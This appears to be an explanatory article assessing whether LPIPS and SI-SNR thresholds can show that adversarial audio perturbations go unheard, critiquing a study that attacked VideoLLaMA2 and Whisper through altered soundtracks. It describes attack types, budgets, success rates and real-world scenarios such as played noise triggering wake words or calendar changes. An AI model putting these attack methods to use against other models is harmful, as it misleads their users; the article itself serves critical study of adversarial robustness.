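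Participants answered "same" for 27.9% of the distorted pairs and "different" for the other 72%. They answered "same" for 70.4% of the check pairs. Since 80% of the check pairs were identical, participants must have called at least 12% of the identical pairs different. Some of the differences they reported in the distorted pairs were therefore probably guesses or mistakes, but most of the distortions were visible even when shown this briefly.

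The paper calls this a test of just noticeable differences, but participants saw only one distorted version of each patch, so the test does not find the smallest change people can notice. That would require showing the same distortion at several strengths to find where people begin to detect it. The analysis uses only the order in which a metric ranks the pairs. A good metric should give its smallest distances to the pairs that people most often called the same.

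The researchers scored each network or other method on both the forced-choice test and the same/different test, and reported a correlation of 0.928 between the two sets of scores. Methods that did well on one test tended to do well on the other, which is evidence that the forced-choice answers reflect more than personal taste. The figure is not the correlation between LPIPS values and the probability that someone notices a change. The two sets of scores could agree closely even if every method predicted noticing badly.

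*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) lists the same/different scores, taking those for LPIPS from earlier work. Each score is an average precision. A program sorts the pairs from the smallest distance to the largest. At each pair that people called the same, it calculates the percentage of "same" pairs so far, and then it averages these percentages. A metric that puts every "same" pair ahead of every "different" pair scores 100. A random order scores roughly the percentage of "same" pairs in the whole list, which was about 28 for the two kinds of distortion together.

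| Method | Ordinary distortions | Distortions made by neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 51.9 | 67.9 |
| MS-SSIM (SSIM at several scales) | 36.2 | 63.8 |
| Squared pixel difference | 33.7 | 58.2 |
| Linear prediction | 55.9 | 63.2 |

Severo and colleagues propose the method in the last row. It predicts each pixel from its neighbours and compares the prediction rules for the two images, without a neural network or any human judgments. It did better than LPIPS on the ordinary distortions, which include added noise, and worse on the others.

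If a single LPIPS value separated the changes that people notice from those they miss, LPIPS would score 100. It falls short partly because three people often disagree about a faint change, and no metric can match all of them. But a score of 51.9 also means that many visible distortions received smaller distances than distortions that people missed. Any cutoff would misclassify many pairs, even on the kind of patch the researchers designed LPIPS for.

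### Why no value marks the start of noticing

LPIPS has no built-in threshold because Zhang and colleagues fitted its weights to people's choices between two altered patches. During training, the program computed the distance from the original to each altered patch, and a small additional network used the two distances to predict which patch people had chosen. The program then adjusted the weights and the small network together to improve the predictions.

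Suppose one patch has twice as much noise as the other. People will mostly choose the less noisy patch as closer to the original, whether both noises are barely visible or both are glaring. Training therefore rewards a smaller distance for that patch, but nobody can tell from the choices whether its noise was visible by itself. The overall size of the distances is also arbitrary. If every distance were ten times as large, the small network could be trained on the larger numbers and predict the choices just as well, but a cutoff of 0.08 would have to become 0.8.

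Researchers could still calibrate a threshold by collecting viewers' same/different answers at several strengths of a distortion and finding the LPIPS value at which, say, half of the viewers detect it. The threshold would apply only to that version of LPIPS, kind of image and way of viewing it. Zhang and colleagues do not propose a threshold.

Calibrating LPIPS would require specifying the backbone, the network that supplies the features. AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet have different filters and fitted weights, so they generally give the same pair of images different scores, even though they rank images about equally well. On the official software's PyPI page, *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, the developers make AlexNet the default and recommend VGG for training other programs with LPIPS. Users can also switch off the fitted weights or choose an older release, and the developers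 ask them to state in publications which version they used. Hussain and colleagues write that they used "AlexNet or VGG", without saying which network produced their scores.

The scores also depend on the range of the pixel values. The software is designed for colour images with values from −1 (black) to 1 (white), but many programs store values from 0 to 1. If a user forgets to convert them, the network receives a picture with half the contrast and nothing darker than medium grey. No fixed correction can repair the score, because the filters don't respond in proportion to contrast and the normalisation also changes the result.

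Image size affects the LPIPS score because each filter covers a fixed number of pixels. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide. Doubling the width of both pictures also doubles the width of every speck of noise, so different filters respond to it. Shrinking the pictures can average out fine noise before it reaches the network. When Zhang and colleagues tested the features on TID2013, they used five image sizes, from 128 to 512 pixels on the shorter side. In their description of LPIPS, Hussain and colleagues give neither the image size nor the range of pixel values, so another team would have to guess both to reproduce a score of 0.08.

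### When the picture is a spectrogram

Hussain and colleagues treat the log-mel spectrograms of the clean and perturbed recordings as images with a single channel, like black-and-white photographs. The networks take three colour channels as input, and the usual solution is to supply the same picture in all three. Filters that detect colour contrasts then have none to detect.

It is reasonable to try LPIPS on log-mel spectrograms because the mel scale and the logarithm roughly follow how people judge pitch and loudness. Spectrograms also discard phase, each wave's position within its cycle, and listeners often don't notice changes in phase. For example, delaying the steady tone by 0.125 milliseconds lowers its SI-SNR to 0 dB but barely changes its spectrogram, so LPIPS should stay close to zero.

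The logarithm also makes noise in pauses change the picture more than noise under loud speech does. Suppose an added hiss is at −50 dB in some frequency band. In a pause where the clean recording is at −80 dB, the hiss raises the level by 30 dB and brightens the picture considerably. Where the voice is at −10 dB, the same hiss raises the level by less than a thousandth of a decibel. This resembles masking, though only within a single frequency band and time slice.

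Discarding phase can also hide audible differences. A click and a short burst of hiss can have the same energy in every band within one 25-millisecond slice, so their spectrogram columns would look alike, although a listener may hear the first as a sharp tick and the second as a soft puff.

Both axes of a photograph have the same meaning, and people usually don't notice when the whole photograph moves up by one pixel. In a spectrogram, moving up means a higher pitch. With 80 mel bands covering 0 to 8,000 Hz, a steady hum at 200 Hz that moves up one row rises to about 228 Hz. That is more than two semitones, a change most listeners would hear easily. The LPIPS network applies the same filters at every height and in both directions, and it was not trained to treat a one-row shift as a large change.

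An object in a photograph usually fills one connected area and hides what is behind it. In a spectrogram, a single sung note appears as a stack of separate stripes, one for each overtone, and two simultaneous sounds overlap without hiding each other. Filters that learned to recognise fur or wheels may still respond to the stripes and edges in a spectrogram, but BAPPS contains no spectrograms, so the fitted weights reflect no judgments about sound.

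The loudness range chosen for the picture can change the LPIPS score even when the sound stays the same. The logarithm of zero energy is minus infinity, so a program has to set a floor and treat everything below it as silence. If the floor is 80 dB below the loudest point, a hiss 60 dB below that point in a silent passage appears as dark grey. If the floor is only 40 dB below, the hiss disappears from the picture and cannot affect LPIPS. A narrower range also increases the contrast of the remaining differences. An 8 dB difference covers a tenth of the brightness scale when the range is 80 dB, but a fifth when it is 40 dB.

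Volume can have a similar effect. Doubling every sample raises all levels by about 6 dB, so the whole spectrogram becomes brighter. This doesn't change SI-SNR, but it may change LPIPS, depending on how the spectrograms are drawn. The uniform shift remains if the program uses the same fixed limits for both pictures, but disappears if it stretches each one between its own darkest and brightest points. If Hussain and colleagues rescaled only the perturbed recordings by their peaks before computing LPIPS, their scores may include a change in volume as well as the added sound.

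### Short sounds in a large average

LPIPS averages over all positions in a layer, so a strong change in a small part of the spectrogram has little effect on the result. Suppose the distance is 0.5 in 5% of the spectrogram and zero elsewhere. The average is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, less than a third of 0.08. To reach 0.08, the same change would have to cover 16% of the spectrogram.

In a 10-second clip, 5% of the picture could be half a second of noise across all frequencies, long enough to drown out a word, or a whistle that lasts the whole clip but occupies only four of the 80 bands. A listener might find either one obvious. This arithmetic is simplified, because filters near the edge of the changed area also respond and spread the difference a little further, but the unchanged area still dilutes the difference.

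As with SI-SNR, a short sound affects the average less in a longer recording. Adding 10 seconds of unchanged audio to the clip above would halve the average to about 0.013. Shrinking the spectrogram also weakens short sounds. Reducing the 1,000 or so columns of a 10-second spectrogram to 64, the width of a BAPPS patch, makes each column cover about 156 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond click then blends with the sound around it before LPIPS compares the images.

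Researchers could reduce this problem by computing LPIPS for short sections of the audio and reporting the highest value along with the average. They would still need listening tests to learn which values correspond to changes people notice.

### The precedent for using LPIPS on sound

Hussain and colleagues cite as a precedent *Spectrogram Patch Codec* (Chary and Arjona Ramirez, 2025), which describes a program that compresses speech and later reconstructs it. The program computes a mel spectrogram with 80 bands, divides it into blocks of 4 by 4 cells, and replaces each block with the closest match from a table of 4,096 patterns. It stores only the positions of those patterns in the table, which takes 7,500 bits per second of speech. A second neural network turns the reconstructed spectrogram back into sound.

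LPIPS helped to train the part that compresses and reconstructs the spectrogram. Training minimised the absolute differences between the original and reconstructed spectrograms plus the LPIPS between them. Two other goals were to find good patterns for the table and, after 20,000 training steps, to produce spectrograms that another network could not distinguish from real ones. A score can be useful in such a mixture if lowering it tends to improve the result, even if no particular value means "inaudible", and the other goals can correct some of its mistakes.

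Chary and Arjona Ramirez tested the finished program on 1,000 recordings, using computed measures of speech quality and intelligibility rather than LPIPS, and compared it with five configurations of existing programs. On ViSQOL, a full-reference quality score, it came fifth of six with 2.82, while the best configuration scored 4.39. On a measure of spectral distance it came last. These results are weak evidence for or against LPIPS, because the programs differ in many other ways and the paper includes no version trained without it. The paper shows that a speech program can be trained with LPIPS on spectrograms, but it reports no listening test and so gives no evidence that the score predicts what listeners notice.

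Other audio compression designers have used features that a network learned from sound. *L3AC* (2025) describes a program trained partly to reduce the distance between the features that a speech recogniser computes for the original recording and for the reconstruction. This avoids treating sound as a photograph, but such features would need to be checked separately against listeners' judgements. A speech recogniser learns to produce the same transcript for a clear voice and a hoarse one, so its features may leave out differences that people hear.

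## The audio attack study that called LPIPS 0.08 and 0 dB low distortion

VideoLLaMA2 and similar models take a video, its soundtrack and a written question, and answer in words. Hussain and colleagues tested whether changing only the soundtrack could make them answer wrongly. They posted the study as a preprint in January 2026, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) published a later version that July.

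The perturbation is a single 10-second sound added to the soundtrack of every video and repeated every 10 seconds in longer ones. The video frames and the question stay unchanged. The LPIPS scores compare log-mel spectrograms of the clean and perturbed soundtracks rather than video frames.

The perturbation budgets were large, at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 on a waveform scale of −1 to 1. GhostPrefix, an attack on speech recognisers, used a budget of 0.02, a fifteenth of the smallest of these. A budget of 1.0 lets the perturbation be as strong as the strongest sound the file can hold. If a voice has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1 and the perturbation stays at a limit of 0.3 throughout, the SI-SNR is about −9.5 dB. With a limit of 1.0, it could fall to −20 dB. These budgets therefore allow scores far below 0 dB, and an attack that scores close to 0 dB has probably stayed well below its limit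 most of the time.

An attack on the model's audio encoder (the part that turns sound into numbers for the language model) succeeded 49.2% of the time with a budget of 0.3 and 73.51% of the time with a budget of 1.0. Hussain and colleagues list distortion scores by attack type, not by budget, so their tables don't show how much more audible the larger budget made the sound.

### The 96% attack is not the low-distortion attack

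The preprint compares seven attacks that differ in what the perturbation is meant to do inside the model. The success rates below are for VideoLLaMA2 on AVQA, a set of questions about videos of everyday scenes. With clean sound, the model answered 95.6% of the test questions correctly. The values in the energy column are calculated from the SI-SNR values, assuming that each SI-SNR came from a single clip and that the added sound was unrelated to the clean sound.

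| Attack | What the perturbation is meant to do | Success rate | LPIPS | SI-SNR | Energy of the added sound, relative to the clean sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | All of the aims below together | 96.03% | 0.14 | −6.23 dB | 4.2 times |
| Encoder | Change the audio encoder's output | 89.12% | 0.08 | −1.77 dB | 1.5 times |
| Audio attention | Make the model rely more on the sound | 56.21% | 0.06 | 0.33 dB | 0.93 times |
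| Visual attention | Make the model rely less on the pictures | 18.72% | 0.07 | −1.02 dB | 1.3 times |
| Random attention | Scramble which parts of the input the model relies on | 17.24% | 0.06 | 0.05 dB | 0.99 times |
| Hidden state | Change the numbers inside the language model | 15.13% | 0.06 | 0.56 dB | 0.88 times |
| Answer | Make the correct answer less probable | 10.27% | 0.22 | −11.48 dB | 14 times |

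The abstract reports a success rate of up to 96% and attacks that can succeed at low perceptual distortion, with an LPIPS of at most 0.08 and an SI-SNR of at least 0 dB. The success rate and the distortion figures come from different attacks. The combined attack reaches 96% but misses both thresholds, and the sound it adds has about four times the energy of the original. The encoder attack meets the LPIPS threshold but not the SI-SNR threshold.

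Only the audio-attention, random-attention and hidden-state attacks meet both limits. The abstract is still literally correct, because the audio-attention attack changed more than half of the model's correct answers to wrong ones. But a reader who combines the two claims will conclude that a low-distortion attack succeeded 96% of the time, when the table supports 56%.

Even the lower success rates are uncertain, because another table in the preprint contradicts some of them. That table lists the model's accuracy under each attack, which is 91.0% for the random-attention attack. If that attack had made 17.24% of the correct answers wrong, accuracy could be at most 83.5%, even if every originally wrong answer had become right. The visual-attention attack has the same problem, since its accuracy is listed as 92.0% but could be at most 82.1% given its reported success rate. The two tables may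 come from different runs or different test questions. If 91.0% is right, the random-attention attack's success rate was between 5% and 9%.

The thresholds seem to come from these results. Hussain and colleagues cite no listening experiment or earlier standard for either number. In their discussion, they point to the encoder attack (LPIPS 0.08) and the audio-attention attack (LPIPS 0.06), and they describe the SI-SNR scores of both as "near-zero or positive". The encoder attack, however, falls below the 0 dB SI-SNR threshold. All three attacks with a positive SI-SNR have an LPIPS of 0.06, so the same three would have met both thresholds if the LPIPS limit had been 0.06.

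The ACL version covers a fourth model and simulates how a room's echoes would alter the sound. Its abstract repeats both thresholds and the 96% success rate but doesn't mention listeners.

### The argument that the scores are low

The encoder attack added sound with about a ninth of the energy of the answer attack, the most distorting of the seven, but succeeded almost nine times as often. The three attacks that meet both thresholds have nearly equal energy, but their success rates range from about 15% to 56%. Loudness alone can't explain either result, so Hussain and colleagues have good reason to say that the structure of the added sound matters.

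They also have a reason to think that people might not mind the sound. They started each perturbation from a recording of ringing bells in one of the AVQA videos, and found that the result sounded more natural on its own than a perturbation started from random noise. Videos of everyday scenes are full of incidental sounds, so someone who hears faint bells behind a street scene, and has never heard the clean soundtrack, may assume the bells came from a nearby church.

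*Adversarial Music*, a 2019 paper on voice assistants, describes an attack based on the same idea. It uses inconspicuous background music to stop a device from recognising its wake word. The music is meant to be heard and only has to pass for something a person might be playing.

Finally, the original sound may remain audible under the perturbation. Hussain and colleagues argue that this is true even at negative scores, where the added sound is stronger than the original, provided that the added sound is structured. This is reasonable, since people regularly follow a conversation over music that is just as loud. A viewer who can still hear the speech and the barking dog might say that nothing important has changed.

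### What is missing from the argument

Being quieter than the answer attack is weak evidence of low distortion, because that attack adds 14 times the energy of the clean sound and, in the version in the table, hardly works. An attack can distort the sound far less and still be obvious. Hussain and colleagues remark that 0 dB means equal energies, which is hard to reconcile with calling the distortion low.

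The arguments about bells and about the original remaining audible concern the weaker meanings of "imperceptible", that a person notices nothing odd or that they still understand the content. These attacks may be imperceptible in both senses, but SI-SNR and LPIPS can't show whether they are in either. An SI-SNR of 0 dB could come from bells, a buzz, a second voice or static, and a listener would react differently to each.

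The preprint reports no listening test that could show whether people notice the perturbations. Hussain and colleagues write in their ethics statement that the evaluation required no human annotations. Their remark that the bell-based perturbations sound more natural is an informal impression of the perturbation played alone, whereas a viewer would hear it mixed with a soundtrack. They also observe that the perturbed and clean waveforms look similar when overlaid. This is little evidence of how similar they sound, because a plot of a 10-second waveform mostly shows its loudest moments, and sound added in the pauses is easy to overlook.

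The result may also not pass as ordinary bells. The program cuts off any part of the bell recording that exceeds the amplitude limit. With a limit of 0.3, a bell stroke that peaks at 0.6 loses the top half of its wave, which adds harsh overtones. The program then keeps changing the sound to make the model fail, and Hussain and colleagues don't measure how much of the bell survives. In a one-minute video, the same 10 seconds would play six times, and exact repetition can give away an artificial sound. Bells would also be more surprising in a video of someone folding laundry than in one of a town square.

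The LPIPS scores are harder still to interpret, because the preprint doesn't say which of two networks produced them.

### Whether Whisper responds mainly to the size of the distortion

Hussain and colleagues also tested their perturbations, which were made for VideoLLaMA2, on Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI. They added the perturbations to recordings of people reading audiobooks and measured the rise in word error rate, where a rise of 1 means 100 percentage points. They conclude that Whisper responds mainly to the size of the distortion and much less to what the perturbation was designed to do.

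| Attack | LPIPS | SI-SNR | Rise in word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.22 | −11.48 dB | 0.972 |
| Combined | 0.14 | −6.23 dB | 0.491 |
| Encoder | 0.08 | −1.77 dB | 0.959 |
| Visual attention | 0.07 | −1.02 dB | 0.100 |
| Random attention | 0.06 | 0.05 dB | 0.062 |
| Audio attention | 0.06 | 0.33 dB | 0.047 |
| Hidden state | 0.06 | 0.56 dB | 0.036 |

The order of the attacks mostly supports them. Going down the table, SI-SNR improves with every row, and the rise in errors shrinks with every row but one. Without the encoder attack, the relationship between SI-SNR and the rise in errors is almost perfectly linear across the other six attacks, with a correlation of −0.996.

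But the encoder attack is far above that line, which predicts a rise in error rate of about 0.19 at −1.77 dB. The actual rise was 0.959. The visual-attention attack has almost the same distortion scores, only 0.01 lower in LPIPS and 0.75 dB higher in SI-SNR, but it raised the error rate by a tenth as much. The combined attack causes far more distortion than the encoder attack on both metrics, but it raised the error rate by about half as much. So the encoder attack harms Whisper in some way that neither metric captures. With all seven attacks included, the correlation weakens to −0.74.

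Different recordings might explain part of this. Hussain and colleagues list the same distortion scores beside the question-answering and Whisper results, so the scores probably don't describe the audiobook recordings. But louder or quieter speech would change every attack's SI-SNR by roughly the same number of decibels, so the encoder attack's score would still be inconsistent with the others.

The study also describes the encoder attack in two incompatible ways. In the discussion of question answering, the attack is an example of high success with low distortion. In the discussion of Whisper, it is one of the attacks that "induce substantial distortion", which is meant to explain its 97.38% success rate there. Its LPIPS is 0.08 and its SI-SNR is −1.77 dB in both places. Without a threshold based on listening, we can't tell which description is right.

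The Whisper result is at most a hint of how the audio sounds to a person. People can often follow speech that a recogniser gets completely wrong, so an error rise of 0.959 doesn't mean that they would fail to understand the words, or that they would notice the change.

### What an average over many clips hides

The attack adds the same perturbation to every soundtrack, so its effect depends on how loud each soundtrack is. Hussain and colleagues report a single SI-SNR for each attack, presumably the mean over many clips.

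Suppose a perturbation with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05 is added to two recordings. A rock concert with an amplitude of 0.2 would have an SI-SNR of about +12 dB, and a quiet garden with an amplitude of 0.0125 would have one of about −12 dB. The mean is 0 dB, but neither clip resembles a recording at 0 dB. In the concert, the perturbation has a sixteenth of the clean sound's energy, and the music may cover much of it. In the garden, it has 16 times the energy of the birdsong, so a listener would hear little besides the perturbation.

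Adding up the energies of both clips before taking the ratio gives about +9 dB, because the concert supplies nearly all of the clean energy. A table could therefore list the same perturbation on the same two clips as 0 dB or 9 dB, depending on the averaging method.

A mean just above the threshold also leaves many clips below it. The mean for the audio-attention attack is 0.33 dB. If the clips' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 dB, about 48% of them are below 0 dB. The actual spread might be wider or narrower, but everyday videos vary a great deal in volume, and the perturbation doesn't adapt to them.

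The more serious problem is that the successful attacks and the low distortion may come from different clips. If the perturbation misled the model in the garden clip, where it drowns out everything else, but failed in the concert clip, a table would show a 50% success rate at a mean of 0 dB, even though the only successful attack was at −12 dB. The preprint doesn't separate the scores of clips where the attack worked from those where it failed. Adding a column to do this would require no new experiments and would show whether the model fails at the distortion described in the abstract.

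Averaging affects LPIPS in the same way. A hiss or a bell changes a quiet clip's spectrogram much more than a loud one's, so a mean of 0.06 could come from many scores near 0.02 and some above 0.15.

### Levels in audio watermarks

An audio watermark is a faint signal that a program adds to a recording so that software can later identify the recording, for example as the output of a voice generator. Watermark designers, like attackers who want to go unheard, must add a sound that machines detect and people don't. They also report SI-SNR, so watermarks and attacks can be compared directly.

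The guideline of the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry, which represents record companies, is that watermarked audio should have an ordinary signal-to-noise ratio above 20 dB, so the watermark has less than a hundredth of the recording's energy (Xiang and Huang, 2007, *Robust Audio Watermarking Against the D/A and A/D Conversions*). The ordinary ratio is nearly the same as SI-SNR when the added sound is weak and unrelated to the recording.

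In *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) trained AudioSeal, one of the best-known current watermarking programs, with a measure inspired by masking, so that the watermark follows the sounds that can hide it. Three later papers reported similar SI-SNRs for it: 25.32 dB in *XAttnMark* (2025), 26.00 dB in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), and 25.8 and 26.6 dB for two versions in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026). All three papers also tested WavMark, which aims for a high SI-SNR, and the 2026 paper tested Perth, which has the strongest watermark of the three programs.

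| Added sound | SI-SNR | Energy relative to the clean sound |
|---|---|---|
| WavMark watermark | 35.9 to 38.25 dB | 1/3,900 to 1/6,700 |
| AudioSeal watermark | 25.3 to 26.6 dB | 1/340 to 1/460 |
| Industry guideline (ordinary ratio) | above 20 dB | less than 1/100 |
| Perth watermark | 15.8 dB | 1/38 |
| The three attacks that meet both thresholds | 0.05 to 0.56 dB | 0.88 to 0.99 |

The hidden-state attack had the highest SI-SNR of the seven attacks, but its energy would still have to fall by almost 99% to meet the industry guideline, and by a factor of about 350 to match AudioSeal.

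People may still hear traces of a watermark at 26 dB, at least in some recordings and when they listen for them. In a MUSHRA test in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, listeners gave AudioSeal's output an average of 77 out of 100 and WavMark's 72. Twelve listeners in *XAttnMark* gave higher scores, around 91 for both AudioSeal and that paper's own watermark, and around 95 for the clean recordings. *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (2026) reports an ABX test and describes the watermarks of both AudioSeal and WavMark as close to imperceptible.

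A higher ratio doesn't reliably make a watermark harder to hear either. AudioSeal received a better average rating than WavMark in a test where its SI-SNR was about 12 dB lower, although the margins of error overlap. *High Resilience Diverse Domain Multilevel Audio Watermarking with Adaptive Threshold* (2017) reports a more extreme example from a speech recording, in which a watermark at 60.24 dB received an average opinion score of 4.33 out of 5 and a different kind of watermark at 33.20 dB received 4.58. The difference in the scores is small, but the extra 27 dB clearly didn't produce a higher one. Xiang and Huang considered the ordinary ratio unsuitable for measuring audio quality because it ignores how people hear, and they set the strength of their own watermark with an automatic model of hearing.

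Watermark designers want a recording that people can't tell from the original. An attacker who only needs the added sound to pass for background bells has an easier task and doesn't need 26 dB. Still, the people who most often use SI-SNR for sounds meant to go unheard work at 15 dB or above, and all of them would consider 0 dB a failure. One published guideline is 20 dB.

### Whether an attack has to go unnoticed

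An audible attack can still matter. Gilmer and colleagues argue that researchers who study a set of attack rules for security reasons should describe at least one realistic situation in which those rules would bind an attacker. They don't require every hypothetical threat to exist already, but they consider an honest attempt at such an example the bare minimum. If the rule is that nobody may notice the added sound, the situation must include someone who would hear it and could do something about it.

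Often nobody listens to the audio before the model decides, as when a company uses a model to sort thousands of uploaded videos. An uploader trying to mislead the model can then add a loud perturbation without any risk at that stage. The uploader could also delete or replace the soundtrack, but the model might still answer correctly from the pictures, whereas the combined attack left VideoLLaMA2 with only 3.9% of its answers correct. LPIPS and SI-SNR hardly matter to this uploader. The relevant comparison is between the perturbation and other loud sounds, such as the original bell recording at the same volume.

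If people will watch the video, the uploader has to care how it sounds, but perhaps no more than someone illegally streaming a boxing match does. A news organisation that checks footage against an earlier copy is at the other extreme, because its staff can play both versions and have good reason to look for a difference.

An attack can also work when people hear the sound, as long as they take it for ordinary background noise. In *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan et al. (2026) played noise through the air near models that respond to speech. Noise played during a conversation made the model's answers considerably worse. Other sounds could make the model respond as though someone had said its wake word, or carry out an instruction such as changing a calendar entry. The noise can affect anyone nearby who is using such a model.

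The attacks in Hussain and colleagues depend on other conditions that may be harder to meet than going unheard. The attacker needs full access to the model's internals. Perturbations from the answer attack had success rates of 4.61% and 3.62% on two other models. The combined attack's success rate fell from 96.03% on everyday scenes to 13.80% on questions about musical performances. An attacker who knows exactly which model will process a video, and roughly what the video contains, is unusual but not impossible, since anyone can download VideoLLaMA2.

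The simulated room acoustics in the ACL version suggest a different situation, in which someone plays the perturbation from a loudspeaker while another person is filming. Everyone present hears it directly, at a volume the attacker chooses, and the camera records it with the rest of the scene. No clean soundtrack of that scene exists for them or later viewers to compare with what they hear. An experimenter could compute both scores in a simulation, but whether the attack arouses suspicion would depend on how people interpret the bells.

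## How closely the two metrics follow human quality ratings

Hussain and colleagues report no listening test, but engineers who compress speech, remove noise or separate music have often compared computed scores with listeners' ratings. In such a study, people rate many distorted recordings, and the researchers calculate how well those ratings agree with a metric computed for the same recordings.

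Studies express the agreement between a metric's scores and human ratings as a correlation between −1 and 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores and ratings follow a straight line, and Spearman's compares only their rank orders. Kendall's is the share of pairs of recordings whose scores and ratings are in the same order, minus the share in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.2 means agreement on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

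### What a correlation implies near the point of noticing

Suppose recordings are spread evenly over a quality scale from 0 to 100, and a metric estimates each one's quality with a random error that has a standard deviation of 14 points. The correlation between the metric and quality is then about 0.90. Among recordings between 90 and 100, the correlation is only 0.20, because the errors are the same size but the real differences in quality are smaller than the errors. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed works at this end of the scale, so a high correlation over a wide range is weak evidence of how well the metric works there.

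A correlation can't supply a threshold either, because adding 20 dB to every SI-SNR would leave it unchanged.

Most of these studies mix many kinds of distortion, so a low correlation isn't conclusive evidence against a metric. SI-SNR, for example, can rank different strengths of the same hiss correctly even if it ranks a hiss against an echo badly, because doubling the strength of a hiss in a recording lowers SI-SNR and makes the hiss easier to hear.

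### SI-SNR and ratings of compressed speech and separated music

*Assessing Speech Quality Metrics for Evaluation of Neural Audio Codecs* (Mack, Topaloglu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of metrics covered here. It tested 17 settings of neural codecs, which are programs that use neural networks to compress and reconstruct sound, on each of 100 clean speech recordings. Listeners rated each result from 0 to 100 alongside the reference and a poor-quality anchor, with about seven ratings per file.

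SI-SNR was among the weakest of the 45 metrics that Mack and colleagues tested. The best, a neural network that compares the recording with its reference, reached a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with human ratings. PESQ, an older standard for telephone speech, reached 0.73. Mack and colleagues say SI-SNR's poor result is to be expected, since a neural codec generates speech that can sound right without reproducing the original waveform. An attack that adds a sound to a file leaves the original waveform in place, so SI-SNR's poor result on codecs is weak evidence about how it performs on attacks.

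Music separation offers a fairer test, because some programs filter the original mixture and others generate a new recording. In *Towards Reliable Objective Evaluation Metrics for Generative Singing Voice Separation Models*, Bereuter, Stahl and colleagues (2025) ran three filtering programs and two generative ones on 50 songs. Thirty listeners from the audio community heard the true vocal track and then a program's version, which they graded from 1 ("degradation is very annoying") to 5 ("degradation is inaudible"). Each of the 250 clips received 12 grades. This scale measures noticeability more directly than a general quality rating does, because its top grade means that the listener heard no degradation.

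*Musical Source Separation Bake-Off* (Jaffe and Burgoyne, 2025) collected about 30 ratings per track from online listeners with some musical experience. *Embedding-Based Intrusive Evaluation Metrics for Musical Source Separation Using MERT Representations* (Bereuter and Sontacchi, 2026) averaged both sets of ratings over listeners before analysing them. The table gives the Spearman correlations of these averaged ratings with SI-SNR and with a metric that compares features from MERT, a neural network trained on music.

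| Recordings | SI-SNR | MERT features |
|---|---|---|
| Singing test, programs that filter | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Singing test, programs that generate | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Singing test, all programs | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Bake-Off, vocals | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Bake-Off, drums | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Bake-Off, bass | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Bake-Off, other instruments | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Bake-Off, everything together | 0.49 | 0.69 |

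SI-SNR follows human quality ratings moderately well for vocals that a program extracts by filtering the mixture, but it barely follows them when the program generates a new voice. The MERT features follow the ratings more closely than SI-SNR in every row of the table.

Agreement with individual listeners is lower because listeners disagree with each other. Jaffe and Burgoyne calculated a Kendall correlation for each listener, and the average for SI-SNR was 0.19. This means that SI-SNR ranked about 60% of pairs of recordings in the same order as a single listener did. For bass, the correlation was 0.084, which corresponds to 54% of pairs. The bass recordings differed little in quality, which lowers any metric's correlation.

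The same ratings show that listeners don't treat all added energy alike. Researchers can split the remainder in SI-SNR into leakage from other instruments and artefacts, which are new sounds the program created. In Bereuter and Sontacchi's analysis, a ratio that counts only artefacts had a correlation of 0.49 with the ratings, compared with 0.35 for one that counts only leakage. Jaffe and Burgoyne also conclude that artefacts affect listeners' judgments more. This gives some support to the idea that viewers would mind a bell less than an unnatural noise with the same energy. But the listeners rated quality, not how noticeable the sounds were, and a leaked guitar can be obvious without sounding bad.

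In *Correlations Between Objective and Subjective Evaluations of Music Source Separation* (Rumbold, Tzanetakis and Pardo, 2024), online participants graded 450 separated tracks for artefacts and for sound from other instruments. None of five metrics, including the ordinary signal-to-distortion ratio, had a correlation above 0.246 with their grades. By contrast, *Perceptual Errors in Music Source Separation* (2025) reports that this ratio generally follows listeners' ratings, although some errors bother listeners far more or far less than the ratio indicates.

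SI-SNR might follow human ratings more closely if it compared spectrograms instead of waveforms. *On loss functions and evaluation metrics for music source separation* (2022) found that metrics computed on spectrograms, including this version of SI-SNR, agreed best with the ratings of 15 listeners, though the test covered only four songs. For speech enhancement (removing noise and other defects from speech), *Lessons Learned from the URGENT 2024 Speech Enhancement Challenge* (2025) recommends using several kinds of metric together.

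### Ratings of noise at known levels

Kandpal, Nieto and Jin tested four metrics on music recordings that they had degraded and then tried to restore (*Music Enhancement via Image Translation and Vocoding*, 2022). They compared the metrics with 9,095 answers from 211 listeners. A metric that compares spectrograms at several resolutions had the highest rank correlation with those answers, at 0.56. They did not test SI-SNR, but a related signal-to-noise ratio that weights frequencies and scores short segments separately reached 0.5.

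The restoration method that scored best on all four metrics left robotic-sounding artefacts. Listeners rated it 3.01 out of 5 and another method 4.06.

This study's ratings are more useful here than its correlations because Kandpal and colleagues also had listeners grade music with background noise at known levels.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Noise energy relative to the music | Rating of clean music | Rating of noisy music |
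|---|---|---|---|
| 15 dB | 1/32 | 4.46 | 3.04 |
| 10 dB | 1/10 | 4.27 | 2.71 |
| 5 dB | about 1/3 | 4.24 | 2.48 |

At 15 dB, the noise lowered the average rating by 1.4 points, so many listeners must have heard it. At the attack study's limit of 0 dB, the noise would have 32 times as much energy. Kandpal and colleagues used white noise at 0 dB as the low anchor of their listening test, to represent bad quality. Their clips were three-second recordings of single instruments, in which background noise is easier to hear than in a busy street scene, and a bell-like sound might have received better ratings than noise. Still, the table is direct evidence that listeners can hear ordinary noise far below the level the 0 dB limit allows.

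### Image metrics on spectrograms

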